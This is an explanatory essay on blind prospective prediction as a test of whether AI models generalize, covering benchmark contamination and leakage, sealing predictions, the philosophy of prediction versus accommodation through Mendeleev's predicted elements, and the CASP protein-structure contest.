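# Blind prospective prediction as evidence that AI models generalize beyond their training data

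## What blind prospective prediction is and what it can rule out

Blind prospective prediction is a way to test a theory, a person or a computer model. The predictor commits to an answer before it has access to the outcome, and a scorer later compares the two by a rule stated in advance. The method is older than computing. Philosophers of science still debate whether a successful prediction is stronger evidence than an equally good fit to known facts, often citing the chemical elements that Mendeleev predicted. Structural biologists have used the method in a regular contest, CASP, since 1994.

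People who evaluate AI have a more mundane reason to want blind prospective prediction. Suppose a model scores 90% on a hard test. It may have learned something general about the subject, or its training data may have contained the answers, or questions so similar that copying the pattern was enough. The score would be the same in each case, but readers usually want to know how the model will do on problems nobody has written yet, and that depends on which explanation is true.

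### Three explanations and some vocabulary

Suppose an uncle says he can predict football scores. His niece asks him for the score of last year's cup final, and he gets it right. He may have read it in the newspaper. This is *retrieval*, which means recalling or looking up a stored answer instead of working it out. Or he may remember that the same two sides, with nearly the same players, drew 1–1 a week earlier, and repeat that score. This is *near-neighbour success*, a correct answer on a new item that is due to the item's close resemblance to items in the training data. Or he may understand football well enough to be right about teams unlike any he has watched. Only this last case is *generalization*, which is correct performance that neither retrieval nor resemblance to training items explains.

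The niece was asking for a *retrodiction*, a "prediction" of something the world already knew. She could make the question fairer by giving her uncle only newspapers from before the match and telling him to ignore everything else. An organised test of this kind is called a *backtest*, and it fails if one of the newspapers carries an advertisement for the winners' parade. That would be *temporal leakage*, which is any route by which information from after the supposed prediction date reaches the predictor or shapes the test. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data, as if the uncle had studied from a scrapbook with the quiz answers pasted in.

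Now suppose the uncle spends a month in a cabin without news. The day he left is his *training cutoff*; for a model, this is the date when, according to its developer, the training data ends. Quizzing him on his return about that month's matches is a *time split*, a test made of items published after the cutoff, whether or not anyone sealed the predictions. This works if no news reached him in the cabin. In a blind prospective test, he writes down his predictions for Saturday's scores on Friday and gives them in a sealed envelope to a neighbour, who opens it on Sunday. If he also publicly posts his predictions, the points system and the method of analysis before kick-off, that is a *pre-registration*. Someone should also compare his points with those of a cousin who always backs the home side. The cousin is the *baseline*, a simple or established method run on the same items.

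### Why a held-out test set is often not enough

Machine learning researchers usually guard against overestimating a model's performance by using a held-out test set. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes the textbook procedure, in which researchers fit candidate models on a training set, choose among them on a separate validation set, and then measure the chosen model on a third set that they use only once. If all three sets are independent draws from the same source, the final score is an unbiased estimate of how the model will do on further draws from that source.

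For a large language model, the tester would first need to know what was in the training data, and developers mostly do not disclose this. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rated 13 developers on 100 points of disclosure. The mean score was 41, and companies tended to do badly on the questions about data. Test sets are also available on the open web, where developers gather their training text. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, practitioners put them there for everyone to use, although under statistical theory they should be kept locked away.

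OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits a popular set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to check whether they had memorized parts of the test. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact wording from the problem statement, for some of the tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's ID. This shows that the models could retrieve some of the test material from memory. It is harder to establish how much of each model's score came from retrieval, though OpenAI also found signs that models were more likely to solve problems that had been in their training data.

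Exact copies of test problems are easy to find in training data, because a filter can search for matching strings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that are worded differently from a test problem but have the same solution. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

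The team then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half left out of training, but stayed flat on a separate set of detective puzzles. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items but didn't share their solutions had almost no effect. When the team diluted the duplicates to roughly their natural rate, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy still rose by 10 to 11 points. These results come close to demonstrating near-neighbour success in a controlled experiment. The comparison with the detective puzzles is weak, though, because Olmo 3 already scored near chance on them before this training, so a modest general improvement might not have shown up.

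A model can also retrieve answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that browse the web while they answer, mostly on medical questions. The agent they studied most closely found a page that gave the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, and it got 97.5% of those right. The effect on overall scores was smaller, at most about 4%, partly because the agent could answer many of the questions without such a page.

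Scientists who use machine learning in their research have a similar problem called leakage, in which information about the test gets into the building of the model by any path. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed the literature and found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. Some errors are crude, such as having no separate test set. Others are easy to miss, such as duplicates on both sides of the split, an input that stands in for the outcome, or training data from later than the test data. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had problems of this kind. In political science, four papers had reported that complex models predicted civil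 wars better than logistic regression, an old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models no longer had an advantage.

These totals cover only the research that someone has checked, so they are not a rate for science as a whole. AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the figure of about 650 papers a likely "vast underestimate", because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies they sample. Careful people leak data too. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than a decade of contests at Kaggle, a platform where thousands of teams compete to build the best model for a task. In a contest about detecting alien radio signals, the organisers had processed the files in order of their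 correct label and left the timestamps on, so competitors could work out the labels from the timestamps. A subtler leak came from processing the artificial signals with lower-precision arithmetic than the real background, a tiny difference that was enough on its own to tell them apart.

Reusing a test can also undermine it. A developer who checks each new version against the same test and keeps whatever scores best is fitting the model to the test, even if no test item ever enters the training data. For a long time, this did surprisingly little damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public rankings with final rankings on fresh data in over a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of serious harm. Researchers also rebuilt two image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet,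 but the order of the models barely changed, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new pictures.

One explanation is that developers react only to clear new records, so each round of testing reveals very little about the test items. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens as the number of ranking criteria grows. Let *k* be the number of models that developers submit, each chosen using earlier results. If the benchmark ranks models on a small fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only in proportion to log *k* to keep the best score accurate. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log *k* and users can weight them freely, the test set has to grow in proportion to √*k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would then require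 a test set ten times as large, rather than twice as large.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four real language-model benchmarks, using throwaway entries that sent each question to one of two existing models. When the leaderboard revealed task-by-task results for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the attacker finished first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. When it revealed only new record overall scores, this happened in 49% of trials. The attack was deliberate and used thousands of submissions, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. On present evidence, contamination is the bigger worry for language models.

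### Making a test blind

A blind test withholds the answers, which is simpler than proving that a model's training data never contained them. The safest questions to use are those whose answers nobody knows yet. Sculley and colleagues give the example of CAFA 5, a contest in which 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do. The organisers published the proteins' sequences before laboratories had determined their functions, then waited several months for the results before scoring. In the Konwinski Prize, teams submit models that fix software bugs, and the organisers freeze the models for three months and test them on bugs that people report in the meantime. Organisers can also commission new problems, as the AI Mathematical Olympiad does, but the test then stays blind only if the problem-setters keep the answers secret.

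Whether a test stays secret also depends on where the model runs. A tester who sends secret questions to a model on a company's server has shown them to the company and must trust it not to keep them. Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked from the moment anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. Kaggle avoids this problem by running competitors' models on its own machines, with no network connection.

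The researcher then seals the prediction so that a stranger can later verify that it existed before the outcome and has not changed since. Researchers usually do this by depositing the prediction with a third party. The research registries OSF and AsPredicted issue a time-stamped document, which the researcher can publish immediately or keep private until later. For predictive models, Hofman and colleagues suggest two deposits. The researcher makes the first before any training, recording the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the measure of success and the baselines, and makes the second after training but before first looking at the test set.

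Where a prediction has to stay secret, its author can publish a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one comma in the document changes the whole string. The author publishes the string now and the document later, and anyone can recompute the hash to see that they match. (A very short prediction needs some random text added to it. Otherwise a reader could hash the name of every election candidate and see which one fits.)

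In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) showed how sealing a prediction with a hash can go wrong. They announced that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner a year before the election, and they published the hash of a document naming that person. On the same page, they admitted that they had made twelve documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. They used MD5, a hash function that cryptographers had broken in 2004. A hash can seal a prediction only if the hash function makes it practically impossible to find two documents with the same hash.

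Even with a sound hash function, anyone can cheat by publishing twelve different hashes in twelve places and later revealing only the one whose prediction came true. The remedy is to report every attempt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented a similar problem on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers. A policy let a few large companies test many versions in private and publish only the best. In simulations, picking the best of ten versions added about 100 points to the top score. Real submissions of identical or nearly identical models confirmed that the practice raises scores. The published score can mislead even if none of the private tests was contaminated.

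Someone with no stake in the result should do the scoring, and the rule should be fixed before the outcome. Different rules can make a claim look strong or weak, and a researcher who saw the results first could publish whichever they preferred. Hofman and colleagues discuss earlier work on predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right nearly 100% of the time, because hardly any posts do, while a model that predicted the number of re-posts explained about 35% of the variation.

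The scoring rule also has to be a good one, which sealing does not ensure. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not reliably solve, and judged that 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

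### Why a time split is weaker than a seal

Many evaluations of language models rely on dates instead of sealed predictions. The researcher collects questions published after the model's training cutoff and reasons that the training data cannot contain the answers. This is much easier than waiting for future outcomes, and much better than no safeguard. But the answers are already public when the test runs, so the result can be trusted only if the cutoff is accurate and the researcher does not rewrite the model's instructions and rerun the test to improve the score.

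A model's knowledge can run a few months past its stated training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers do not publish this date for the benefit of testers. The date may describe only the main body of training text and leave out material that the developer collected later from users. The release date is the firm limit, provided that nobody has since changed the model's weights or standing instructions.

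Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tried to measure training cutoffs from models' answers. They asked models 1,713 questions about news events, in date order, and looked for the points at which accuracy dropped. For xAI's Grok-4, the drop came in late 2024, in line with the company's stated date. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it came in September 2023, ten months before the stated date, while the model gave September 2021 when asked. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, with patchy knowledge in between. A tester should not start the test period at an early drop, because the training data may still include some coverage of later events.

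Some researchers use the time split to detect contamination. If a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones, the older questions have probably leaked. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that nothing leaked. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight models from four developers on mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months and found no drop after the cutoff. There may have been no leak, but the result could be the same if both the old and new questions closely resembled examples in the training data, because the models could then rely on those examples to answer either set.

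### What a pass is worth: a worked example

Bayes' rule quantifies the difference between these tests. In this example, retrieval, near-neighbour success and generalization each start with a one-third probability of being how a model gets its answers. Each explanation has a pass rate, which is the probability that the model would pass a given test if that explanation were true. After a pass, the probability of an explanation is its pass rate divided by the sum of the three pass rates. The pass rates below are invented for illustration. Each cell gives the pass rate, followed by the probability of that explanation after a pass.

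| Test | Retrieval | Near-neighbour success | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | 0.9 → 0.35 | 0.8 → 0.31 | 0.9 → 0.35 |
| Blind test, familiar kind of target | 0.1 → 0.06 | 0.8 → 0.44 | 0.9 → 0.50 |
| Blind test, dissimilar targets | 0.1 → 0.08 | 0.2 → 0.17 | 0.9 → 0.75 |

A model can do well on the retrospective test however it works, so a pass barely changes the probability of each explanation. Making the test blind lowers the pass rate for retrieval to 0.1, which allows for lucky guesses, so a pass nearly rules retrieval out. It does little to distinguish near-neighbour success from generalization, because new questions resemble old ones and a model that relies on resemblance can still pass. A pass strongly favours generalization over near-neighbour success only when the targets are unlike anything in the training data.

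Repeating blind tests on targets similar to the training data is a poor substitute for testing on dissimilar ones. Each pass on similar targets favours generalization over near-neighbour success by 0.9 to 0.8, a factor of 1.125, so ten independent passes give a factor of about 3.2. A single pass on dissimilar targets gives 0.9 to 0.2, a factor of 4.5.

The arithmetic treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but a real model may retrieve one answer, match a pattern for the next and work out a third. It also assumes that the tester can tell which targets are dissimilar from the training data. Sculley and colleagues would exclude any test item within a certain distance of a training example, but they leave the distance and how to measure it to be decided case by case. When the training data is open, a tester can search it for close relatives of the targets, as Spiesberger and colleagues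 did, though they call their counts lower bounds. When the data is closed, the tester has to argue from what is publicly known in the field, or report scores separately for targets with and without known relatives.

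## Mendeleev's predicted elements, and whether prediction counts for more than fit

In the 1840s, the philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill disagreed about whether a scientific theory deserves extra credit for predicting something new. Whewell held that a theory could not get a surprising prediction right by chance. Mill thought that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not sway scientists. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) recounts the debate since then, in which philosophers contrast prediction with *accommodation*, or fitting facts already known.

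### The gaps in the table

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 63 known elements by atomic weight and found that similar properties recurred at regular intervals. He had to leave gaps to keep similar elements in line, and he took these gaps to be undiscovered elements. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, point out that he put question marks at atomic weights 45, 68 and 70 that same year. By 1871 he had provisionally named these elements eka-boron, eka-aluminium and eka-silicon (*eka* is Sanskrit for "one") and written ten pages describing them.

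Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, describes Mendeleev's method as interpolation. Eka-silicon sat between silicon and tin in its column, with arsenic next to it in its row, so Mendeleev expected its properties to fall between theirs. Eka-boron was harder because he did not trust boron as a guide and knew little about the heavier elements in its group, so he reasoned mainly from calcium and titanium on either side. In a translation that Chemical News printed in 1880, he placed eka-boron's oxide between aluminium oxide and magnesium oxide in strength as a base. The philosopher Andrea Woody has questioned whether he worked from the table, but *How Mendeleev issued his predictions* finds compelling evidence that he did.

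The table below compares some of Mendeleev's predictions with modern measurements. He wrote down the predicted atomic volumes in 1870. Atomic volume is atomic weight divided by density.

| Predicted element | Atomic weight | Atomic volume | A detail he got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium (gallium, found 1875) | 68; measured 69.7 | 11.5; measured 11.8 | Melting point between those of aluminium and indium. Gallium melts at 30°C, below both. |
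| Eka-boron (scandium, found 1879) | 44; measured 45.0 | 15; measured 15 | Hydrogen sulphide would precipitate it. It does not. |
| Eka-silicon (germanium, found 1886) | 72; measured 72.6 | 13; measured 13.6 | Very hard to melt. Germanium melts at about 940°C. |

Mendeleev's best single numerical prediction was the density of the oxide of eka-silicon, the element now called germanium. In his 1889 lecture *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, he recalled that he had expected a relative density of about 4.7 and that the measured value was 4.703.

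The French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium without knowing of Mendeleev's prediction, so neither man could have shaped his work to suit the other's. On the night of 27 August 1875, while working through 52 kilograms of zinc ore, he saw an unfamiliar violet line in a spectrum. He wrote in *About a New Metal, Gallium* that his ignorance may have helped, because the predicted chemistry would have led him to look in the wrong part of his samples.

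The density measurements that confirmed Mendeleev's prediction were not blind. His figures imply a density of 68 ÷ 11.5, or about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. According to STEM Learning (2016), Lecoq first reported 4.9, and Mendeleev got him to check. Lecoq's new measurements were 5.90 and 5.97, and he declared the prediction exactly verified, but by then he knew which answer Mendeleev wanted. Scientists who recheck only the results that disagree with a theory will tend to end up agreeing with it. Here the correction was sound, since the modern value is 5.91. Scerri and Worrall also think it very unlikely that Lecoq skewed his result to please Mendeleev, because he kept insisting that his discovery owed nothing to Mendeleev's work.

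Tellurium shows how the same procedure can go wrong. Mendeleev's arrangement required tellurium to be lighter than iodine, but its accepted atomic weight, 128, made it heavier. In the 1889 lecture he reported that the chemist Brauner had measured it again and found about 125, and he counted this as a success for the periodic law. The modern values are 127.6 for tellurium and 126.9 for iodine, so the old measurement was nearly right and Brauner's was too low. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, bases a general argument against favouring prediction on this kind of worry. He argues that data a theory accommodated are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated, because people who collect data before anyone has made a prediction have no prediction to protect.

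### The elements nobody found

Mendeleev predicted elements for more than thirty years. *Where Mendeleev was wrong* (Lente, 2019) lists 24 predictions, 14 of which match no known element. The count depends on what qualifies as a prediction, because Mendeleev drew at least 65 versions of his table, and some of the listed failures are question marks in drafts he never published. Eric Scerri excludes the drafts and counts about half of Mendeleev's predictions as correct.

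Stewart thinks even this is too harsh. Five of the failures fall after barium, where the table should have had the lanthanides, a series of closely similar metals. Mendeleev left ordinary spaces there instead, and some of his predicted elements were the ones he expected to fill them. Stewart would count the five as a single mistake. He sets aside two more, the "ether" and "coronium", because Mendeleev did not connect them to the properties of any known element. Mendeleev estimated the ether's weight from the ratios between the weights of successive noble gases (1.56, 2.15, 9.5). He guessed that the next ratio would be 23.6 and divided helium's weight by it to get 0.17, about a sixth of the weight of hydrogen.

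The periodic law generalized, though not as far as Mendeleev thought. His three famous predictions were all interpolations among elements that chemists knew fairly well, and his worst failures came where the pattern changed or ended. The three successes relied on the law even though they look a little like inferences from neighbouring elements, because the law identified the neighbours. Without it, a chemist would have had no reason to use zinc and arsenic to predict the properties of two unknown metals.

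Nobody had fixed a rule for scoring the predictions either. When germanium was discovered, Mendeleev first suggested that it was eka-cadmium, another of his predicted elements, and two other chemists proposed that it was eka-silicon. A prediction as loose as "low" can also be scored either way. Atomistry's *Eka-aluminium* lists a "low melting-point" among the correct predictions for gallium, while Lecoq thought the low melting point was hard to reconcile with the theory.

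### Whether the predictions persuaded chemists

The philosopher Patrick Maher argued in 1988 that this history shows scientists giving extra weight to predictions. By his account, chemists were sceptical of a table that fitted 62 elements, but after two of the missing elements were found, they confidently expected the third. Two more fitting elements add very little evidence to 62, so Maher concluded that these two must have counted for more because they were predicted. Peter Lipton, another philosopher, wrote that "sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions". Both cited the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society awarded to Mendeleev in 1882.

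Scerri and Worrall examined the medal citation. The Society had given the medal jointly to Mendeleev and the German chemist Lothar Meyer, whose table was essentially the same but who had predicted no new elements. The citation emphasizes the "marvellous regularity" among elements that chemists already knew and does not mention new ones, which would be strange if the predictions had won the medal.

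They argue that other successes mattered as much as the predicted elements. Mendeleev had used the table to correct accepted atomic weights, changing uranium from 120 to 240 and beryllium from about 14 to 9.4, and later measurements confirmed both changes. In his lecture he rated the beryllium result as highly as the discovery of scandium. Argon had no place in the table when chemists discovered it in the 1890s, and Mendeleev at first took it for a form of nitrogen. After chemists also found helium, neon, krypton and xenon, the family fitted into a new column, and the apparent threat to the periodic law became strong evidence for it.

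The historian Stephen Brush gives the best evidence on Maher's side. He read chemistry journals and textbooks of the period and found that mentions of the periodic law rose sharply after the discovery of gallium, mostly in connection with Mendeleev's prediction. He concluded that chemists did give more credit for predicting an element than for fitting a known one, "but not thirty-one times as much", which is roughly what Lipton's remark would imply. Scerri and Worrall deny that his evidence shows even this. A rise in mentions is better evidence of attention than of belief, and a medal citation is a poor guide to what persuaded individual chemists. The record is consistent with chemists giving modestly more credit for prediction, or no more at all, and it can't settle whether they would have been right to give more.

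### Why a prediction might be worth more

*Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory was built to fit it. In the strong form, prediction is better in itself, while in the weak form it matters because a successful prediction is a sign of something else, such as a sound method.

Maher's own argument is of the weak kind. He imagines one person who watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person predicts all hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 prove correct. The two lists are identical, but the second person's forecast of the hundredth toss deserves far more trust, because predicting the first 99 results is evidence of a reliable method and reciting them is not. A guesser would get all 99 right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6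 in 10³⁰. Even someone who initially saw only one chance in a trillion that the second person had a reliable method should now put the odds that they do at about 6 × 10¹⁷ to one.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The person who watched them and the person who predicted them then seem about equally trustworthy on the next toss, because anyone can see the pattern. The advance prediction mattered in Maher's version because we couldn't see the method behind it.

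Roger White compares the theorist to an archer. Hitting the bullseye is evidence of good aim, unless the archer painted the target around an arrow already in the wall. Similarly, a theory's fit with data is evidence that whatever led the theorist to it tends to lead to the truth, unless she designed the theory to fit those data, in which case the design explains the fit. White regards this as a strong form of predictivism because even an observer with all the theorist's evidence could not be sure how reliable her instruments and standards of evidence were, so her successes would still give that observer evidence of their reliability.

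John Worrall argues that a fact supports a theory as much as a successful prediction would if nobody needed the fact to build the theory, even if people had known it for centuries. Such a fact is *use-novel*. For example, astronomers knew long before Copernicus that planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards across the sky. This has to happen if the Earth moves round the Sun and overtakes other planets, so it fully supports Copernicus's theory. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and had to use the observed backward motion to set the speeds of his circles, so it gives his theory little or no support.

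Gallium is also the kind of case Worrall describes. Lecoq found it without using the periodic table, and he could as easily have found it in 1868. Mendeleev would then have had one more known element to fit in. Scerri and Worrall call it "frankly bizarre" to suppose that gallium would then have supported the periodic law significantly less. Their argument is persuasive as long as Mendeleev would have drawn the same table. But if he had known about gallium, readers would have had to check whether he had adjusted the table to fit it. They don't need to, because gallium was discovered after he published his prediction.

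One objection is that use-novelty makes evidence depend on a theorist's private history. Worrall answers that what matters is whether the theory needed the fact, which others can work out without knowing that history. Deborah Mayo objects that the data used to build a hypothesis can also support it very well. For example, a teacher who averages her class's exam marks has excellent evidence for the average she gets. Worrall can allow for this because he separates a general theory from the numbers that fill in its details. A physicist who already accepts that light is a wave can use an experiment to determine the wavelength of sodium light. The experiment is then strong evidence for that wavelength, but no additional evidence that light is a wave. If the physicist uses the wavelength to correctly predict the result of a different experiment, that result supports both the wavelength and the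 wave theory.

### Overfitting, with numbers

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a more mechanical reason to distrust accommodation. Data contain measurement errors, and a theory that fits the data too closely also fits the errors. This is *overfitting*, and it makes the theory worse at predicting new data. They compare the fictional Penny Predictor, who builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, with Annie Accommodator, who builds hers after seeing all the data.

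Suppose the true rule is that *y* is twice *x*, and each measurement is off by up to 1. At *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the measurements are 1, 1, 5, 5 and 8. Penny sees only the first three and fits the best straight line to them. Her line predicts 6.3 and 8.3 for the other two, which is close to the measured 5 and 8. A parabola passing exactly through her three points would have predicted 13 and 25. Her success is therefore evidence that she did not overfit.

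Annie has all five points and can fit them perfectly with a quartic, a curve with five adjustable numbers, or parameters. Nothing in the fit itself warns her that anything is wrong. But a reader who knows which curve she used can calculate a penalty for its flexibility. The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate a model's predictive accuracy:

Akaike score = log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version − number of parameters

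The log-likelihood measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it equals a constant minus half the sum of the squared differences between the data and the curve. The table leaves out the constant because it is the same for every curve.

| Curve fitted to all five points | Parameters | Sum of squared misses | Akaike score | Value at *x* = 5 (truth: 10) |
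|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 3.6 | −1.8 − 2 = −3.8 | 9.4 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5.0 | 36 |

The line has the higher score despite its worse fit. In a simple case like this one, each unnecessary parameter fits noise, which on average raises the log-likelihood on the old data by half a unit and lowers it on fresh data by the same amount. Subtracting a full unit per parameter corrects for both effects.

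Hitchcock and Sober conclude that whether prediction matters depends on what the reader knows. If Annie also chose a straight line and arrived at the same theory as Penny, it makes no difference that Annie saw the data first. If their theories differ but the reader can calculate both scores, the reader can compare the theories by score, and it still makes no difference that Annie saw the data first. But if the reader doesn't know which theories they chose or how they built them, Penny's successful prediction is a reason to think that her theory has the better score.

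Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006) show in *Bayes Not Bust* that the Akaike score is undefined for some problems and does worse on small samples than a rival method they favour, so the five points here are only an illustration. The score also estimates accuracy only on new data from the same source, so Mendeleev could not have used it to foresee the problem with the lanthanides.

### When nobody can see how the theory was built

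The weak form of predictivism holds up well against these arguments. The date of a prediction matters because it shows that the outcome could not have shaped the theory. When readers can inspect how the theory was constructed, they can check this directly, and the date adds little. White's point implies that the date still has a small value in such cases, since no one can inspect every source of a theorist's reliability, but that value also depends on something being hidden.

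Training a neural network adjusts up to billions or trillions of parameters to fit the data, and nobody can read off from them which facts the network needed for a given answer. The closest equivalent of Worrall's test would be to retrain the network without particular facts and see whether the answer changed. Researchers can do this with small models, but it is very expensive with large ones, and outsiders usually have neither the data nor the computers.

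We can't tell whether a model will predict well by counting its parameters either. The quartic above fitted its data exactly and its prediction for the next point was useless, but a large network can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses this as a puzzle for the usual view that simpler models generalize better, and connects it to the philosophers' debate about accommodation. A penalty of one unit per parameter would rule out many networks that predict well.

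An evaluator of a trained network can therefore see that it fits the data well but not how the fit came about, which is the situation where Hitchcock and Sober think prediction is most informative. This is the best argument for sealed tests of AI models. Old questions can still count as use-novel, and so be good evidence, if a search of open training data finds neither their answers nor closely related questions.

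Mendeleev's record is a reason for caution even when a network's blind predictions succeed. By 1886 he had been right about all three of the elements he had described in detail, but all three lay in parts of the table where the pattern held, so these successes gave chemists no assurance about the spaces after barium.

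## CASP, the blind competition in protein structure prediction

Every two years since 1994, structural biologists, who study the shapes of large molecules in living things, have held the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Teams predict the shapes of molecules before the laboratories that measured them publish the results. This is a better arrangement than Mendeleev had, because he had no agreed way of scoring his predictions and waited between four and fifteen years for the answers to his three famous ones.

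### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Genes specify the order of the amino acids, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape by X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) or cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) can take months or years. They deposit the measured shapes in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

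Most proteins have relatives, in the same species or in others, that descend from a common ancestor. Related proteins tend to keep the same overall shape even after their sequences have drifted apart, so if someone has already measured a relative's shape, a predictor can use it as a *template*. The sequences of relatives are useful even when nobody knows their shapes. A predictor can line up hundreds or thousands of these sequences in a *multiple sequence alignment* and look for *coevolution*, the tendency of certain pairs of positions to change together. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may do harm unless the other changes too, so positions that change together are probably in contact. With enough of these contacts, the predictor can work out the fold.

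### How the contest works

The organisers ask laboratories for structures they have solved but not published, or are about to solve. They release the sequences, and teams send in predicted structures, called models, before a deadline. Automatic servers usually have about three days, and teams with human experts get longer. In the 2026 round, the organisers released targets until 31 July and closed the modelling season on 31 August (CASP, 2026). Until then, CASP required laboratories to keep their data out of papers, preprints, conference materials and the Protein Data Bank. Laboratories had supplied about 1,300 targets over the previous sixteen rounds.

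Independent assessors then compare the models with the measured structures. Assessors can't compete in the part of the contest they judge, and competitors may not contact them directly. Each group can submit up to five models of a target and marks the one it trusts most as number one.

CASP's scoring is less strict than a pre-registration, because assessors start from the measures used in earlier rounds but may add others after the predictions are in. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked how much this freedom mattered for single proteins in the 2024 round by combining nine measures into one ranking and removing them one at a time. The leading groups stayed largely the same. Only a much heavier weight on chemical plausibility, which has little to do with whether the overall shape is right, would have changed the ranking a lot.

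The main measure for single proteins is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one and calculates the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring amino acids in a chain sit about 3.8 ångströms apart. GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 83.75. As a rough guide, a score near 20 is no better than chance, and a score near 50 means the predicted structure has the general layout right.

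A *complex* is two or more chains bound together, so assessors also check whether the chains touch in the right places. The interface contact score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses real contacts or includes false ones. If the real complex has 50 contacts between its chains and a model has 60, 44 of them real, the score is 2 × 44 ÷ (50 + 60), or 0.80. Assessors also use DockQ, another score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of real contacts the model reproduces with how far its chains are from their true positions. They count a DockQ score of 0.5 or more as at least medium quality.

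### AlphaFold2 and the single proteins

For most of CASP's history, a team needed a template to have much chance of predicting the right fold, and the organisers judged targets with and without templates in separate categories. In 2018, teams predicted the folds of most proteins correctly for the first time. Two years later, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind entered the fourteenth round (CASP14) with AlphaFold2, a neural network trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold2 uses a protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and any templates to compute the position of each atom, and it estimates how accurate each part of the predicted structure is.

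When AlphaFold2 competed, the median GDT_TS of the best model for each target rose above 90. It did nearly as well on targets without templates as on easier targets. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) reports that the assessors of the next round therefore judged all single chains together for the first time.

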